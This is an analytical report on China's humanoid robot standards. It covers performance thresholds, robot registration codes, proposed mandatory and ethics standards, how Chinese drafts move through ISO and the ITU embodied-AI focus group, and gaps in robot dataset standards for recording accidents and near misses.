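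| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on flat ground | At least 1 metre per second |
| Readings of the robot's own joints and posture | At least 200 per second |
| Time to calculate a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
| Time between commands to a joint | At most 1 millisecond (recommended) |
| Success in grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% |
| Success in grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% |
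| Weight moved to a set place | At least 15 kilograms (recommended) |
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% |

At 200 readings per second, a robot senses its own posture every 5 milliseconds, so it has about four new readings for each 20-millisecond calculation. A robot walking at 0.5 metres per second moves one centimetre in that time. E said that below 200 readings per second, a humanoid can barely move or moves awkwardly.

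Most of the numbers measure whether a robot can do useful work. A robot can drop one rigid object in ten and still pass the grasping requirement, regardless of where the object lands. Beijing Daily calls the walking-speed limit near people a safety "red line", although it is a recommended maximum in a voluntary standard. Slowing a robot from 1 metre per second to 0.5 cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which should make collisions milder. But the limit doesn't slow a swinging arm or leg, and swinging limbs hit the children in the three accidents of 2026.

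E called the figures a "floor" rather than a "ceiling", and said that the drafters had settled on them after repeated discussions with leading firms, start-ups and users. Every firm consulted had a reason to keep the floor low enough for its own robots to pass. The standards also aim to leave companies free to choose different technical routes, which seems sensible while the technology is changing so quickly.

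### Identity codes and registration

In June 2026, a TC08-led project launched an online platform that registers individual humanoid robots, along with a standard for managing them from manufacture to scrapping. Each robot gets a permanent 29-character code. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), the first two characters give the country, the next four the company, the next six the model and the last 17 the robot's own serial number.

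Zhou (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, describes duties at each stage of a humanoid robot's life cycle. Manufacturers must have a quality control system. Anyone who sells or uses a humanoid in China must have it on record in the product information system. A repairer who replaces a key part must be authorised, link the code to the repaired robot and test the robot again. Handlers must erase all of a robot's data before recycling it.

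Xie, the TC08 chair, gave liability as a reason for the system. After an accident, the manufacturer may blame the user while the user blames the machine, and it is hard to tell who is right without a reliable record. A robot's code lets an investigator connect the machine to its test results, repairs and operating data. The code isn't enough to settle the dispute by itself, because it identifies the robot but doesn't record what the robot did.

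The duty to test after a repair also helps with robots that change after certification, but Zhou mentions it only for key parts. A registration system that tracked new knee joints but not new AI models would miss some of the most important changes.

By June the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies. That is a large share of the market, given that Chinese firms shipped perhaps 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. Unitree had connected all its machines. The June document uses the word "must", but it is not a mandatory national standard, so compliance depends on companies agreeing to it and on local governments choosing to apply it. Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo are among the cities that have agreed to promote it.

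### The nine proposed mandatory standards

Chinese law bars companies from making, importing or selling products that fail a mandatory national standard, so the December 2 notice could matter more than anything the programme has produced so far. The full list reported by Sina Tech mixes ordinary product safety with subjects that few product regulations cover.

| Proposed standard for humanoid robots | What the subject usually involves |
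|---|---|
| Electrical safety | Electric shock, short circuits and overheating |
| Mechanical safety | Crushing, impacts and unstable machines |
| Charger safety | Fire and electrical faults during charging |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Interference with other equipment, and resistance to interference from it |
| Ethical design | Privacy, disclosure and emotional dependence |
| Use of cryptography | Encrypting data and checking who sends commands |
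| Protection of sensitive personal information | Data such as faces, voices and health |
| Data recording system | Records that help to reconstruct an accident |
| Whole-machine management | Probably identity, registration and maintenance |

These are proposed projects, not yet standards in force, and the consultation is about whether to start them. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites anyone who disagrees with a project to email a form between December 3 and 9. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) refers to "draft rules", which makes the process sound further along than it is. Each project is planned to take 18 months, so if they all start soon and keep to schedule, the texts should be ready around mid-2028. Companies will probably get some time after that to comply.

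Over 18 months, the committee may drop a requirement, weaken it or define it so narrowly that it affects few robots. All nine titles refer to humanoid robots, so four-legged robots and delivery carts, which can also knock over a child, would need their own rules.

Press coverage outside China focused on the emotional rules. The mechanical safety standard matters more for physical injuries like those of 2026, and its content is still undecided. It could limit the force of an arm, require a minimum distance from spectators or specify what a robot must do when it loses its balance. Each would reduce a different risk. A committee would probably choose different limits if it assumed the robot would be used around trained adults rather than in a shopping mall.

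The cryptography project may cause trouble with foreign companies. WAPI ran into opposition partly because its algorithm was secret. A new standard could avoid that problem by accepting published algorithms, whether Chinese or foreign. If it accepts only Chinese ones, foreign robot makers would either need a separate design for China or use the Chinese algorithms everywhere to save money.

### The proposed rules on ethics

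The ethics project covers humanoids that work close to people, in home companionship, elderly care, childcare and public services. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists the standard's planned contents. According to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026), UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft it.

A robot would have to tell people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. This would matter more for lifelike robots than for today's humanoids, which mostly look like machines. It would also matter more for small children or people with dementia who think a friendly voice is human. The standard will need to specify what counts as telling people, since a light on the chest is easier to ignore than a spoken reminder, but a constant spoken reminder would be very irritating.

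The proposal would also limit "excessive emotional companionship" and prohibit robots from inducing emotional dependence in users. Users would be able to turn off the robot's emotional mode with a single control, and would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand. Stan reports that MIIT argues "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens human dignity and that existing standards overlook simulated emotion.

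Some of these requirements would be far easier for a laboratory to test than others. An inspector can press the switch and see whether the robot stops expressing affection. It is much harder to establish whether a robot induces dependence, because dependence develops over weeks or months and some lonely people may become attached to a machine that does nothing to encourage it. The drafters could instead prohibit particular behaviours, such as pleading with an owner not to switch the robot off. A laboratory could test for those, but a manufacturer could find other behaviours that have the same effect.

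Consent to intimate contact raises a practical problem in care. A robot that helps an old man out of bed has to put its arms around him. If the standard counts this as intimate contact, he would have to confirm his consent every morning, and if he has dementia, someone else may have to do so for him. Allowing one general confirmation during setup would be more convenient but protect him less.

The proposal requires informed consent, automatic protection in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data, such as records of people's faces. The robot would have to delete stored data within set periods, and all of its data would have to be irreversibly destroyed at the end of its life. These deletion rules could conflict with the proposed data recorder. An accident investigator would want camera images from the minutes before a robot hit someone, while the person who lives with the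 robot would want images of the bedroom deleted quickly. One common solution is to keep overwriting a short recording and save it only after an impact, but this method would not preserve evidence of a harm that nobody noticed at the time.

Finally, each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace ethical violations to whoever is responsible. The June registration standard already has a permanent code, and the ethics standard would make one compulsory. The code could also help the authorities link a robot to its household. People's privacy will depend on who may search the register and for what reason, and a rule against altering the code doesn't determine that.

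Two days earlier, on November 30, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued similar ethical guidelines for research on all intelligent robots, not just humanoids. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry visible markers of what they are, and developers of robots for children, the elderly or disabled people should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. People should also be able to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation. The guidelines set out principles for developers, while MIIT's standard would make some of them a condition for selling a humanoid.

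### Industrial coordination or a bid for influence?

The programme can be read as normal industrial policy, since MIIT writes similar guidelines for other industries. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) was a draft for artificial intelligence, and MIIT and SAC's *国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2024版）* (2025) covers smart manufacturing. A guideline for humanoids therefore does not by itself show that China has special international plans for them.

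The programme also addresses real problems at home. E gave the example of parcel sorting, where companies count "items per hour" in different ways, so buyers can't compare their claims. A UBTECH vice-president told Hua that there were no agreed standards for customers to use in accepting a robot or for regulators to use in supervising it. Shared interfaces should make parts cheaper, because suppliers would not have to study each robot separately. The two main targets in the draft guideline, 100 standards and 200 companies, would make sense even if China exported no humanoids.

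Participants' stated aims partly support the other reading. Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) says the province wants its laboratories and firms to "seize the right to speak on standards in cutting-edge fields". The sentence concerns national standards, so Anhui may be thinking mainly of competing with Beijing and Shenzhen rather than of gaining influence abroad. Hua's experts are more explicit about foreign competition, hoping the standards will strengthen China's position in the global robot industry.

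The timing is better evidence. E said that traditional industries usually start mass production and add standards later, while for humanoids the authorities wanted guidance from leading firms at the start. According to the published explanation of the decision-making standard, there was no comparable foreign standard to adopt. Foreign committees that start later will therefore find a complete Chinese text to accept, amend or reject, though writing first doesn't prove that China intended to lead other countries.

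China also has a growing commercial interest in foreign rules. Its robot exports rose by about 52% in 2025, to $1.74 billion, according to the commerce ministry's *出口商品技术指南* (2026), which covers robots of all kinds. The guide explains foreign standards and market requirements to Chinese exporters, so for now China is helping its companies comply with other countries' rules. Those companies would save money if foreign rules resembled the ones they already follow at home.

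Chinese standards could also spread abroad through open-source software. Foreign developers who adopt free Chinese software may also adopt its data formats and interfaces, without an international committee voting on them. Xie, who also heads the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source organisation, argued in July that standards and open source should develop together as a common technical base for the industry.

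Domestic aims explain more of the programme's contents than the pursuit of prestige abroad. A government interested only in prestige would have little reason to regulate the repair of robot knee joints or the inspection of substations. The work also prepares China for international negotiations. UBTECH, Unitree and Xiaomi have already settled some of their differences over the national texts, and the registration platform could supply records from tens of thousands of robots. Chinese delegates can take the texts and any such records to ISO and the ITU, where many other countries have neither a finished text nor a comparable number of robots.

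## How national drafts enter ISO and the ITU

China's six national standards for humanoid robots will take effect in April 2027 whether or not other countries approve. To turn one into an ISO standard, China would need the votes of other countries' national bodies. At the ITU, a Chinese company or research institute can propose a text directly, and members mostly decide by consensus.

### From proposal to published standard at ISO

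ISO and the IEC share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. They revise it regularly, and details such as the length of a ballot can change between editions. Suppose China's national body wanted an international standard based on its recommendation that humanoids walk at no more than 0.5 metres per second near people. The usual route has six stages:

1. *New work proposal.* China sends the proposal to ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, preferably with a first draft and the name of a project leader. P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The project starts if two-thirds of those voting approve it and at least five of them, including China, commit experts to the work.
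2. *Working draft.* Experts in a working group turn the proposal into a text. They decide by consensus and don't vote as countries.
3. *Committee draft.* National bodies receive the text and send comments, usually over two to four months. The committee can skip this stage if the text is mature.
4. *Draft international standard.* Every national body in ISO may vote, including those outside the committee. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
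5. *Final draft.* If the experts make technical changes after that vote, national bodies vote again under the same two rules. They can accept or reject the final draft but can't amend it.
6. *Publication.* ISO publishes the standard, typically 18 to 36 months after the project began.

TC 299 has 33 P-members. If all of them vote in stage 4 and nobody else does, a quarter of the votes is 8.25, so it takes nine objections to block the draft. Those nine would block it even if the other 24 members, or 73%, approved it.

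The number of objections needed to block a draft depends on who votes. ISO doesn't count abstentions, so if nine of the 33 P-members abstained, 24 votes would remain and seven objections would be enough. If all 33 voted and the committee's ten observing members voted in favour, opponents would need eleven of the 43 votes. A sponsor can therefore help its draft by persuading countries with little interest in robots to vote for it.

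ISO also disregards negative votes that don't give technical reasons. Nine countries therefore couldn't block a draft just because it was Chinese, although engineers determined to object can nearly always find a technical reason. China has one vote and would need eight partners to block someone else's draft, while European countries vote separately and could probably find nine objectors among themselves.

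A P-member can also ask ISO to put an existing national standard straight to the vote in stage 4. China used this fast track for its wireless security standard, WAPI, and lost the vote. The fast track saves time, but other countries have to vote on a text that their experts did not help write. China would probably do better to submit a robot standard at stage 1 and accept two years of amendments.

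### Influence before the vote

By the time countries vote, experts have settled most of the text. The country that proposes a standard also proposes its initial scope. A standard on walking speed, for instance, wouldn't cover a robot's swinging arm unless somebody argued for widening it.

The project leader, who often comes from the proposing country, maintains the draft and chooses the wording for what the group has agreed. The convenor chairs the working group, sets its agenda and judges whether it has reached consensus. ISO's definition of consensus doesn't require unanimity, only that no important interest still opposes the text on a substantial point. A convenor therefore has some freedom to decide that an objection is minor.

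A number in the first draft also has an advantage over later suggestions. An expert who thinks 0.5 metres per second is too fast around small children has to propose another limit and justify it. If nobody has tested other speeds, the group may keep 0.5 because no other limit has better evidence behind it.

A country can usually send several experts to a working group, unless the committee sets a limit. Ten Chinese engineers can attend every call, answer every comment and write the annexes that nobody else has time for. They can't outvote two Germans, though, because the group doesn't decide by the number of experts on each side.

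### How the ITU differs

Companies and institutes that join the ITU's standards arm can submit proposals in their own names. For example, *Technical requirements of embodied artificial intelligence teleoperation data collection systems* (ITU, 2025) came from sources including the Chinese payments company Ant Group and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. At ISO, both would have had to go through China's national body.

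An ITU study group, the equivalent of an ISO committee, decides whether to begin work on a proposal, and needs much less international support to do so than ISO does. An ISO project in robotics needs experts from five countries. In contrast, the four listed supporters of ITU's planned *Framework for benchmarking and assessment of embodied artificial intelligence systems*, due in December 2027, are all Chinese: Huawei, Peng Cheng National Laboratory, Ant Group and CAICT.

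The ITU calls its standards Recommendations. Most technical texts go through a fast procedure, in which the study group consents to a draft and members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantial objection, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote. In the traditional procedure, which the European Commission wanted for the facial recognition draft, a single government can block approval at the final meeting. Blocking a draft at ISO might take nine governments, but a government at the ITU has to notice the draft in time and may first have to get it moved to the traditional procedure.

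The ITU already has one Recommendation on embodied AI, F.748.66, *Requirements and framework for embodied artificial intelligence systems* (2025). It defines embodied AI and sets out a general framework for such systems. Study Group 21, which covers multimedia, consented to the text on October 17, 2025, and the ITU approved it under its fast procedure 58 days later, on December 14.

### The focus group on embodied AI

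Study Group 21 was still working on F.748.66 when the ITU held a half-day workshop in Geneva on October 10, 2025. The workshop took place alongside the study group's meeting, according to ITU's *Embodied AI and Multimedia Technology Standards*, so the people who could start new work were already there. Wang Yuntao of CAICT moderated the first session. Wei Kai, also of CAICT, presented an analysis of gaps in existing standards. In his slides, which ITU published, he named cognition, learning and collaboration as the key capabilities of embodied AI.

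The study group then set up a temporary group to decide what to do next. According to ITU's *Terms of Reference* (2025) for that group, a new focus group was only one option. The study group could also have built directly on F.748.66, worked jointly with other standards bodies, or given priority to standards for human oversight and transparency.

The proposal to create a focus group prevailed. ITU's *Consultation* (2025) on it opened on December 22, with a deadline of January 30. Study Group 20, which works on smart cities, sent its views in ITU's *LS on the proposed establishment of the Focus Group on Embodied Artificial* (2026). It had its own interest in the matter because it is preparing ITU's *Guide on the use of embodied artificial intelligence for smart sustainable cities*, a report whose listed supporters are again all Chinese. Study Group 21 created the focus group on February 19,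 2026, and ITU now lists nine working groups under it, on subjects from terminology to open-source software.

ITU's *Terms of Reference* for the focus group describe "cognition, learning, and collaboration" as core capabilities of embodied AI, the same three that Wei had named. They limit the group to "pre-standardization work", preparing material that Study Group 21 may later turn into standards. Members approve documents by consensus. The group lasts one year from its first meeting, unless Study Group 21 extends it.

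Anyone from an ITU member state may take part in the group for free, according to a circular from ITU (2026). The circular lists Wang as chair, and Shin-Gak Kang of South Korea and Avinash Agarwal of India's communications ministry as vice-chairs. Kang also leads the working group on terminology and architecture, and Agarwal leads the one on human alignment and interaction.

The first meeting, which ITU (2026) announced in March, took place online on May 6 and 7. The second was in Geneva on July 11, during a meeting of Study Group 21 and the day after the ITU's AI for Good summit. In a third circular, ITU (2026) called a meeting in Hangzhou for October 13 to 16. Chinese newspapers correctly described this as the group's first meeting outside Geneva, where it had met only once.

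### Who edits what

ITU's *Agreed and updated work programme, including latest references* (2026), dated July 23, lists 22 planned documents and their editors. Twelve have editors from Chinese organisations.

| Area | Documents | With Chinese editors | Other editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology and architecture | 3 | 0 | South Korea, United States |
| Data | 2 | 2 | None |
| Connectivity and interoperability | 3 | 3 | None |
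| Industry applications | 7 | 6 | South Korea, Chile |
| Human alignment and interaction | 4 | 0 | Mainly Spain, Japan and India |
| Evaluation | 1 | 1 | None |
| Gap analysis and roadmap | 2 | 0 | Japan, South Korea |
| Total | 22 | 12 | |

Chinese organisations edit just over half of the programme's documents, but a larger share of those that could become requirements. They edit 11 of the 15 technical specifications, which set out requirements or frameworks, and one of the seven technical reports, which mostly survey a subject.

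Several editors work for companies that also helped write China's national standards. Unitree co-edits a document on managing robot data, and UBTECH edits one on control interfaces for groups of robots. Editors from other countries edit the glossary, which may determine which machines the other documents cover, and the roadmap, which may influence what the ITU works on next.

Two of the documents on human interaction deal with accessibility, and their editors come from Spain, Japan and India. The documents could correct the common assumption that all users have the same abilities. For example, someone who can't speak would be unable to stop a robot that stops only at a shouted command.

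No title in the programme mentions robots falling over, hitting people or stopping safely. One title refers to "safety supervision", but that document concerns robots that inspect power grids. This is partly because the focus group belongs to a study group on multimedia, and ISO already handles much of the physical safety of robots. However, the focus group's terms of reference do include safety and human factors, and a document on household robots, which China Mobile edits, could still cover physical hazards.

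The industries covered mostly reflect who volunteered. Four documents concern power grids and one concerns the home. None covers healthcare, although the group has a team for it, or public entertainment, where robots struck children in 2026. State Grid, China's largest electricity company, edits three of the power grid documents, and CAICT edits the fourth.

The IEC has a committee on robots for power generation and transmission, which ISO lists among the committees with access to TC 299's documents. State Grid may well work there too. But the focus group lets the company's engineers edit a text without first winning an international ballot, and gives them a second venue for promoting their approach.

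### What was on the table in Hangzhou

Nearly 400 experts from 43 countries were due to attend the Hangzhou meeting and consider 104 written contributions. 颉, 涂 and 李 (2026) reported in *43国专家本周聚首杭州滨江，具身智能标准焦点组首次走出日内瓦* that two technical specifications would be up for approval.

The first proposal covers procedures for collecting robot data from several kinds of sensor. Its editors come from CAICT and a research institute of PetroChina, the state oil company. The second concerns robots that find and remove foreign objects inside gas-insulated switchgear, the sealed metal compartments that hold high-voltage equipment. State Grid edits it with Compañía General de Electricidad, a Chilean power company. State Grid bought that company in 2021, so the proposal is less international than it looks.

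Neither specification had a draft in the July programme, so their editors produced texts for approval in less than 12 weeks. ISO normally allows about 12 weeks just for the vote on whether to start a project. A robot for sealed switchgear is a fairly easy case because no member of the public will be inside the compartment with it. Procedures for collecting data could affect many more robots, and experts from other countries had little time to check them.

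It is unclear whether the group approved either text. 颉 and colleagues wrote the day before the meeting began. A short Xinhua report from the third day, *43国专家齐聚杭州 合力推进具身智能国际标准建设* (张 and 崔, 2026), gives the attendance but no decisions.

The meeting also showcased the host city, with plans to take delegates to a local robot exhibition and the finals of a national robot competition. According to 颉 and colleagues, the event would provide a way to turn Chinese innovations into international standards. A CAICT official told Hangzhou Daily that China was beginning to propose topics for international standards and organise global cooperation.

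### Work items that the press called standards

Chinese coverage often treats the focus group's documents as international standards. *中国移动牵头服务于具身智能的云边端协同ITU-T国际标准立项* (赵, 苏 and 唐, 2026) announced that China Mobile was leading a new ITU "international standard" on how robots share computing work with the cloud, due for release in December 2026. The announcement came from China Mobile's research centre in Hangzhou, and its first author appears to be one of the ITU document's editors.

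The project is number 11 in the focus group's programme, and in July it had no draft. When it is finished, the focus group can approve it by consensus and pass it to Study Group 21, which can change the text or leave it as background material. To make it a Recommendation, the study group would have to take it up, agree on a text and consent to it, and members could then comment. The comment period alone took about two months for F.748.66.

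December looks early even for the focus group's own approval. 颉 and colleagues say its next full meeting will be in February or March 2027, so the group would have to approve the document outside a full meeting to meet the December date. The group also plans to meet in June 2027, a month after its first year ends, which assumes that Study Group 21 will extend the group's term.

China Mobile's claim to be leading the work is also somewhat overstated. The programme lists four editors for the document, two from China Telecom, one from Huawei and one from China Mobile.

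The name "technical specification" causes part of the confusion. ISO uses it for documents that its national bodies have approved by vote, but a specification from an ITU focus group has no such approval. A buyer who sees "ITU technical specification" in a robot maker's brochure might reasonably think governments had agreed to it.

The documents in Study Group 21 itself are closer to becoming standards and have attracted less publicity. ITU's *Embodied AI*, an overview of that work, covers general frameworks, data collection and benchmarks. The planned benchmarking standard matters most for safety because it could influence what laboratories measure. If it scored only how often robots complete a task, a robot that bumped into people could still score well.

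### Do more seats bring more influence?

American officials have warned that Chinese representatives in leadership posts could tilt standards against US companies, while Klotz has argued that day-to-day technical work matters more. The ITU's documents list some of the focus group's leaders and all of its editors, so the group can serve as a small test of both views.

The May circular named chairs for only two working groups, Kang's and Agarwal's. Both groups were due to meet in June, and by late July they had produced all five drafts in the programme. Kang is also an editor of three documents and Agarwal of two. None of the seven documents in their groups has a Chinese editor, while 12 of the 13 in the other working groups do. Chairing seems to have given Kang and Agarwal a head start and perhaps some say over who wrote the documents. But people volunteer to lead work they already want to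 do, so the two might have written much the same documents without being chairs.

Their head start didn't last. Both specifications due for approval in Hangzhou came from groups that had no drafts in July. The specifications' editors work for CAICT and large state companies, which can give engineers time to write. This fits Klotz's view better than it fits the American officials' warning.

Wang's post as chair probably explains little of the Chinese share and looks more like a result of CAICT's earlier work. Before the focus group existed, CAICT had helped set the agenda at the October workshop and had already submitted a proposal to the study group.

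In the earlier ITU contests over facial recognition and New IP, leadership posts and large delegations were not enough to overcome organised opposition. But governments had seen political danger in both proposals. A specification for robot data or switchgear is unlikely to alarm a foreign ministry, and if nobody objects, its drafters largely decide its content.

These cases can't separate the effect of holding posts from the effect of China's industry size. An industry that large would probably send many engineers and proposals even if posts brought no advantage. Comparing first drafts with approved texts would be a better test because it would show whose wording survived. The focus group's glossary allows one such comparison. Its editor is Korean, and F.748.66, which 颉 and colleagues describe as Chinese-led, already defines embodied AI. If the glossary adopts that definition, the Chinese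 wording will have survived without a Chinese editor.

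## Standards for robot data

Vision-language-action models learn from recordings of robots at work. Usually a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. Engineers call one recorded attempt an episode. Lock-in is more likely in data formats than in many other parts of robotics.

### What one episode contains

*人形机器人操作任务数据集数据格式要求* (2025), a draft data format from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (SAIAS), includes a sample description of a humanoid dataset. The dataset has 100 episodes and 44,876 video frames at 30 frames per second, so an average episode lasts about 15 seconds. It stores 32 numbers with each frame for the positions of the robot's joints and another 32 for the controller's commands to the joints.

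These numbers are hard to interpret without a description of the robot's body. The seventh joint in the sample is the left shoulder. On the same robot without its three waist joints, the seventh would be the left elbow, and a model trained on carelessly mixed data from the two might bend the elbow when it should raise the arm.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics*, describe one way to organise a full record:

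- *Model*: the robot's body, its sensors and any simulated copy of it.
- *Scene*: the type of place, a map and the calibration of the sensors.
- *Task*: the instruction, the starting state, the objects and the skills involved.
- *Execution*: what the robot sensed, the commands it received, and its movements and forces.

They add that the record must also preserve the outcome, whether success, failure or recovery from a mistake.

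The authors have a stake in the subject. They include the convenor of ISO's working group on humanoid datasets and the leader of its first project, who both work at the Beijing institute that runs the secretariat of China's national robot committee. Several of the paper's measurements also come from the authors' own earlier research. This is a reason for caution about the paper's larger claim that standards are the field's "missing infrastructure," though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

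### Position and time

Each sensor measures from its own position. A wrist camera may locate a cup 30 centimetres in front of the lens, but a model can relate that distance to the robot's reach only if someone recorded where the lens was on the wrist and where the wrist was at that moment.

Engineers also have to agree on where to measure positions from. SAIAS's draft format recommends the midpoint between the robot's shoulders as it stands in the first frame, with x pointing forward, y to the left and z up. If a child's head is 40 centimetres below the robot's shoulders, its z value is −0.4. Software that assumes positions are measured from the pelvis, perhaps half a metre lower, would place the head near the robot's knees. Calibration errors are smaller but harder to spot. If a camera points two degrees away from its recorded direction, an object two metres away will appear about 7 centimetres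 from its true position.

Timing errors can matter even more. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot and a person approaching each other at a combined 2 metres per second. If the timestamps are uncertain by 100 milliseconds, the distance between the robot and the person is uncertain by 20 centimetres. A safety team searching the recordings for every time a robot came within 30 centimetres of someone could miss an approach to 15 centimetres, because the log could show it as 35.

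Some buyers already want better timing than that. A March 2026 list of datasets in demand from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau (北京市经济和信息化局, *高质量数据集需求清单*) includes a request for a dataset on dexterous hands with timestamp errors of at most 16 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, that would leave about 3 centimetres of uncertainty.

### Large datasets that are hard to combine

Two of the best-known open datasets are about the same size. Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many laboratories, has over a million trajectories, or recorded movements, from 22 kinds of robot, covering 527 skills and 160,266 tasks. AgiBot World has 1,001,552 trajectories, totaling 2,976.4 hours and covering 87 skills and 217 tasks in 106 scenes.

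The two projects probably count tasks differently. Taken literally, their totals mean that Open X-Embodiment covers more than 700 times as many tasks with roughly as many recordings. One project might count picking up a red cup and picking up a blue cup as separate tasks, while the other counts both as "picking". A developer who wants varied training data can't tell from the totals which dataset is more varied.

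The Shanghai drafters had a related problem. In an explanatory note to the draft format, SAIAS (2025) reported that existing datasets were made for particular robot models and that companies couldn't pool data from different models. The note lists Xiaomi, UBTECH and the carmaker BYD among the drafters. Each would gain from being able to use the others' recordings, if the others shared them.

Open X-Embodiment is also evidence against the strongest version of Liu and colleagues' argument. Its contributors combined data from 22 kinds of robot without an ISO standard. They needed a common format, but they agreed on one among themselves.

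### ISO 26264-1

China initiated the ISO project on humanoid robot datasets. The first part, ISO 26264-1, covers general requirements. Working group 16 of ISO's robotics committee is responsible for the project. According to the Pudong government's *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data*, the group has 58 experts from 12 countries and regions, including the United States, Britain and Germany. The headline was premature because the project was only beginning.

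The project has moved quickly since then. MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, told its members that comments on the proposal were due by December 3, 2025. DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets* lists January 9, 2026 as the project's start and names a German committee that follows the group's work. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, recorded a working draft on April 1. The committee draft went to national bodies on June 30, according to DPS's *Humanoid robot datasets*, an entry in the Albanian standards register.

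The committee draft is the latest stage DPS recorded. The comment period probably closed between late August and the end of October, and a vote on the draft international standard comes next. At ISO's usual pace, publication would follow between mid-2027 and early 2029.

According to ISO's catalogue, the standard covers datasets from planning to retirement, with requirements for quality, security and privacy. It applies to data for training and testing robot models in industry, services and medicine. It also includes humanoids on wheels, so a machine like Galbot's S1 would count as a humanoid, at least for this standard.

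Liu and colleagues want ISO 26264-1 to give each dataset what they call a passport, which would describe what happened in each episode, how the sensors line up in time and space, where the data came from, and its known faults. The standard is not meant to be a file format, so a developer could keep using any file layout that preserved this information. They propose further parts on manipulation, locomotion, human-robot interaction, and cognition and decision-making.

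### The Chinese standards and training grounds

China is writing more detailed data standards at home. In early 2026, SESEC listed six national or industry projects on data for embodied AI, covering data quality, collection, sources, training grounds, and platforms and systems for generating data. MIIT has since published industry standards on training grounds and training data.

A training ground is a building where operators guide many robots through staged tasks to produce recordings. The one in Beijing covers nearly 6,000 square metres and has more than 150 robots in over 30 mock settings, including homes and shops, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026). The site's director said it had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data, about ten times the length of the AgiBot World dataset.

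Shanghai began standardizing robot data before ISO did. SAIAS's *具身智能语料库建设导则* (2024), a guideline on building data collections for embodied AI, took effect in November 2024. The association circulated its drafts on format and quality in April 2025, and the city released a set of dataset standards that September, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai releases humanoid robot dataset standard* (2025). The company behind Shanghai's national humanoid centre helped draft the format, and the Pudong government says the centre played an important role in the ISO proposal.

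The ISO project and the Shanghai drafts share the idea of managing data from planning to disposal, but ISO is unlikely to adopt everything in the drafts. SAIAS's *人形机器人数据集质量评价* (2025), the draft on quality, generally excludes data that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. It also calls for using Chinese encryption algorithms to transmit classified datasets. Foreign national bodies would probably object to both provisions, and Chinese delegates have little reason to propose them for a general standard on robots.

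Chinese officials also see gaps in their own programme. In an interview with 杨 (2026), Yin Chengxin of the TC08 secretariat said the committee was planning a data working group because its existing groups did not cover the whole life of a dataset. Yin also wanted China to turn its own dataset technology into national and industry standards and to promote "Chinese solutions" abroad. The ISO project was already at the committee-draft stage, so China's international work was further along than some of its domestic work.

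### What a dataset may leave out

SAIAS's draft format lists 14 fields for describing an episode, but only the time and a description of the task are mandatory. A developer may omit whether the robot succeeded, whether it reported a fault and whether a person was controlling it. The table compares the draft with the further ISO parts that Liu and colleagues propose.

| Event or person | SAIAS's draft format | Liu and colleagues' proposed ISO parts |
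|---|---|---|
| Fall | No separate field; may appear as a fault | Locomotion, along with recovery |
| Contact with a person | Optional force data, which need not identify what the robot touched | Human-robot interaction |
| Near miss | No separate field; one example includes distance to a person | No separate part, though the paper discusses near-miss analysis |
| Operator takes over | Optional field for the control mode, not for the moment of takeover | Cognition and decision-making |
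| Bystander | Optional, as movement of people that may affect the task | Proximity and social context, without a definition of a bystander |

The draft groups people walking past with the operation of nearby machines, as things that might affect the robot's task. A developer could comply with it without recording whether the robot endangered any of those people, or whether they were adults or children.

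If a toddler crawls up to a robot that is folding laundry, the operator might stop the arm, wait for a parent to take the child away and then finish the job. The draft requires only a time and a description, such as "fold clothes", for this episode. If the developer fills in the optional outcome, it will be "success". A model trained on this episode may learn to fold clothes well, but nothing in the data marks the pause as the most important part.

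Developers have good reason to record ordinary failures, because a model can learn from them how to recover. Xinhua's *全球首个世界级人形机器人运动会全量数据集发布* (2026) reports that the organisers of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing released over 2,500 hours of data, deliberately including failures and extreme conditions. A later Beijing demand list, 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), includes a request for labels that mark errors in one gripper dataset. But robots often complete their tasks despite near misses, so a system that labels only failed tasks will overlook those near misses.

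Quality checks may remove evidence of danger. SAIAS's draft on quality counts outliers as a sign of possible inaccuracy. Its example is a series of values between 60 and 130 followed by one of 2,000. In a recording from a force sensor, such a spike could be a fault or the moment the robot hit someone. The draft does suggest dividing recordings at events such as collisions, which would help preserve evidence of these events, but only as one of several options in an annex.

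Storage costs also encourage companies to delete data. One remote-control setup that Liu and colleagues cite produces about 185 megabytes per second, or nearly 670 gigabytes an hour. A company is likely to keep the 15 seconds in which a robot folds a shirt and delete the minutes before and after, when people may have been walking past.

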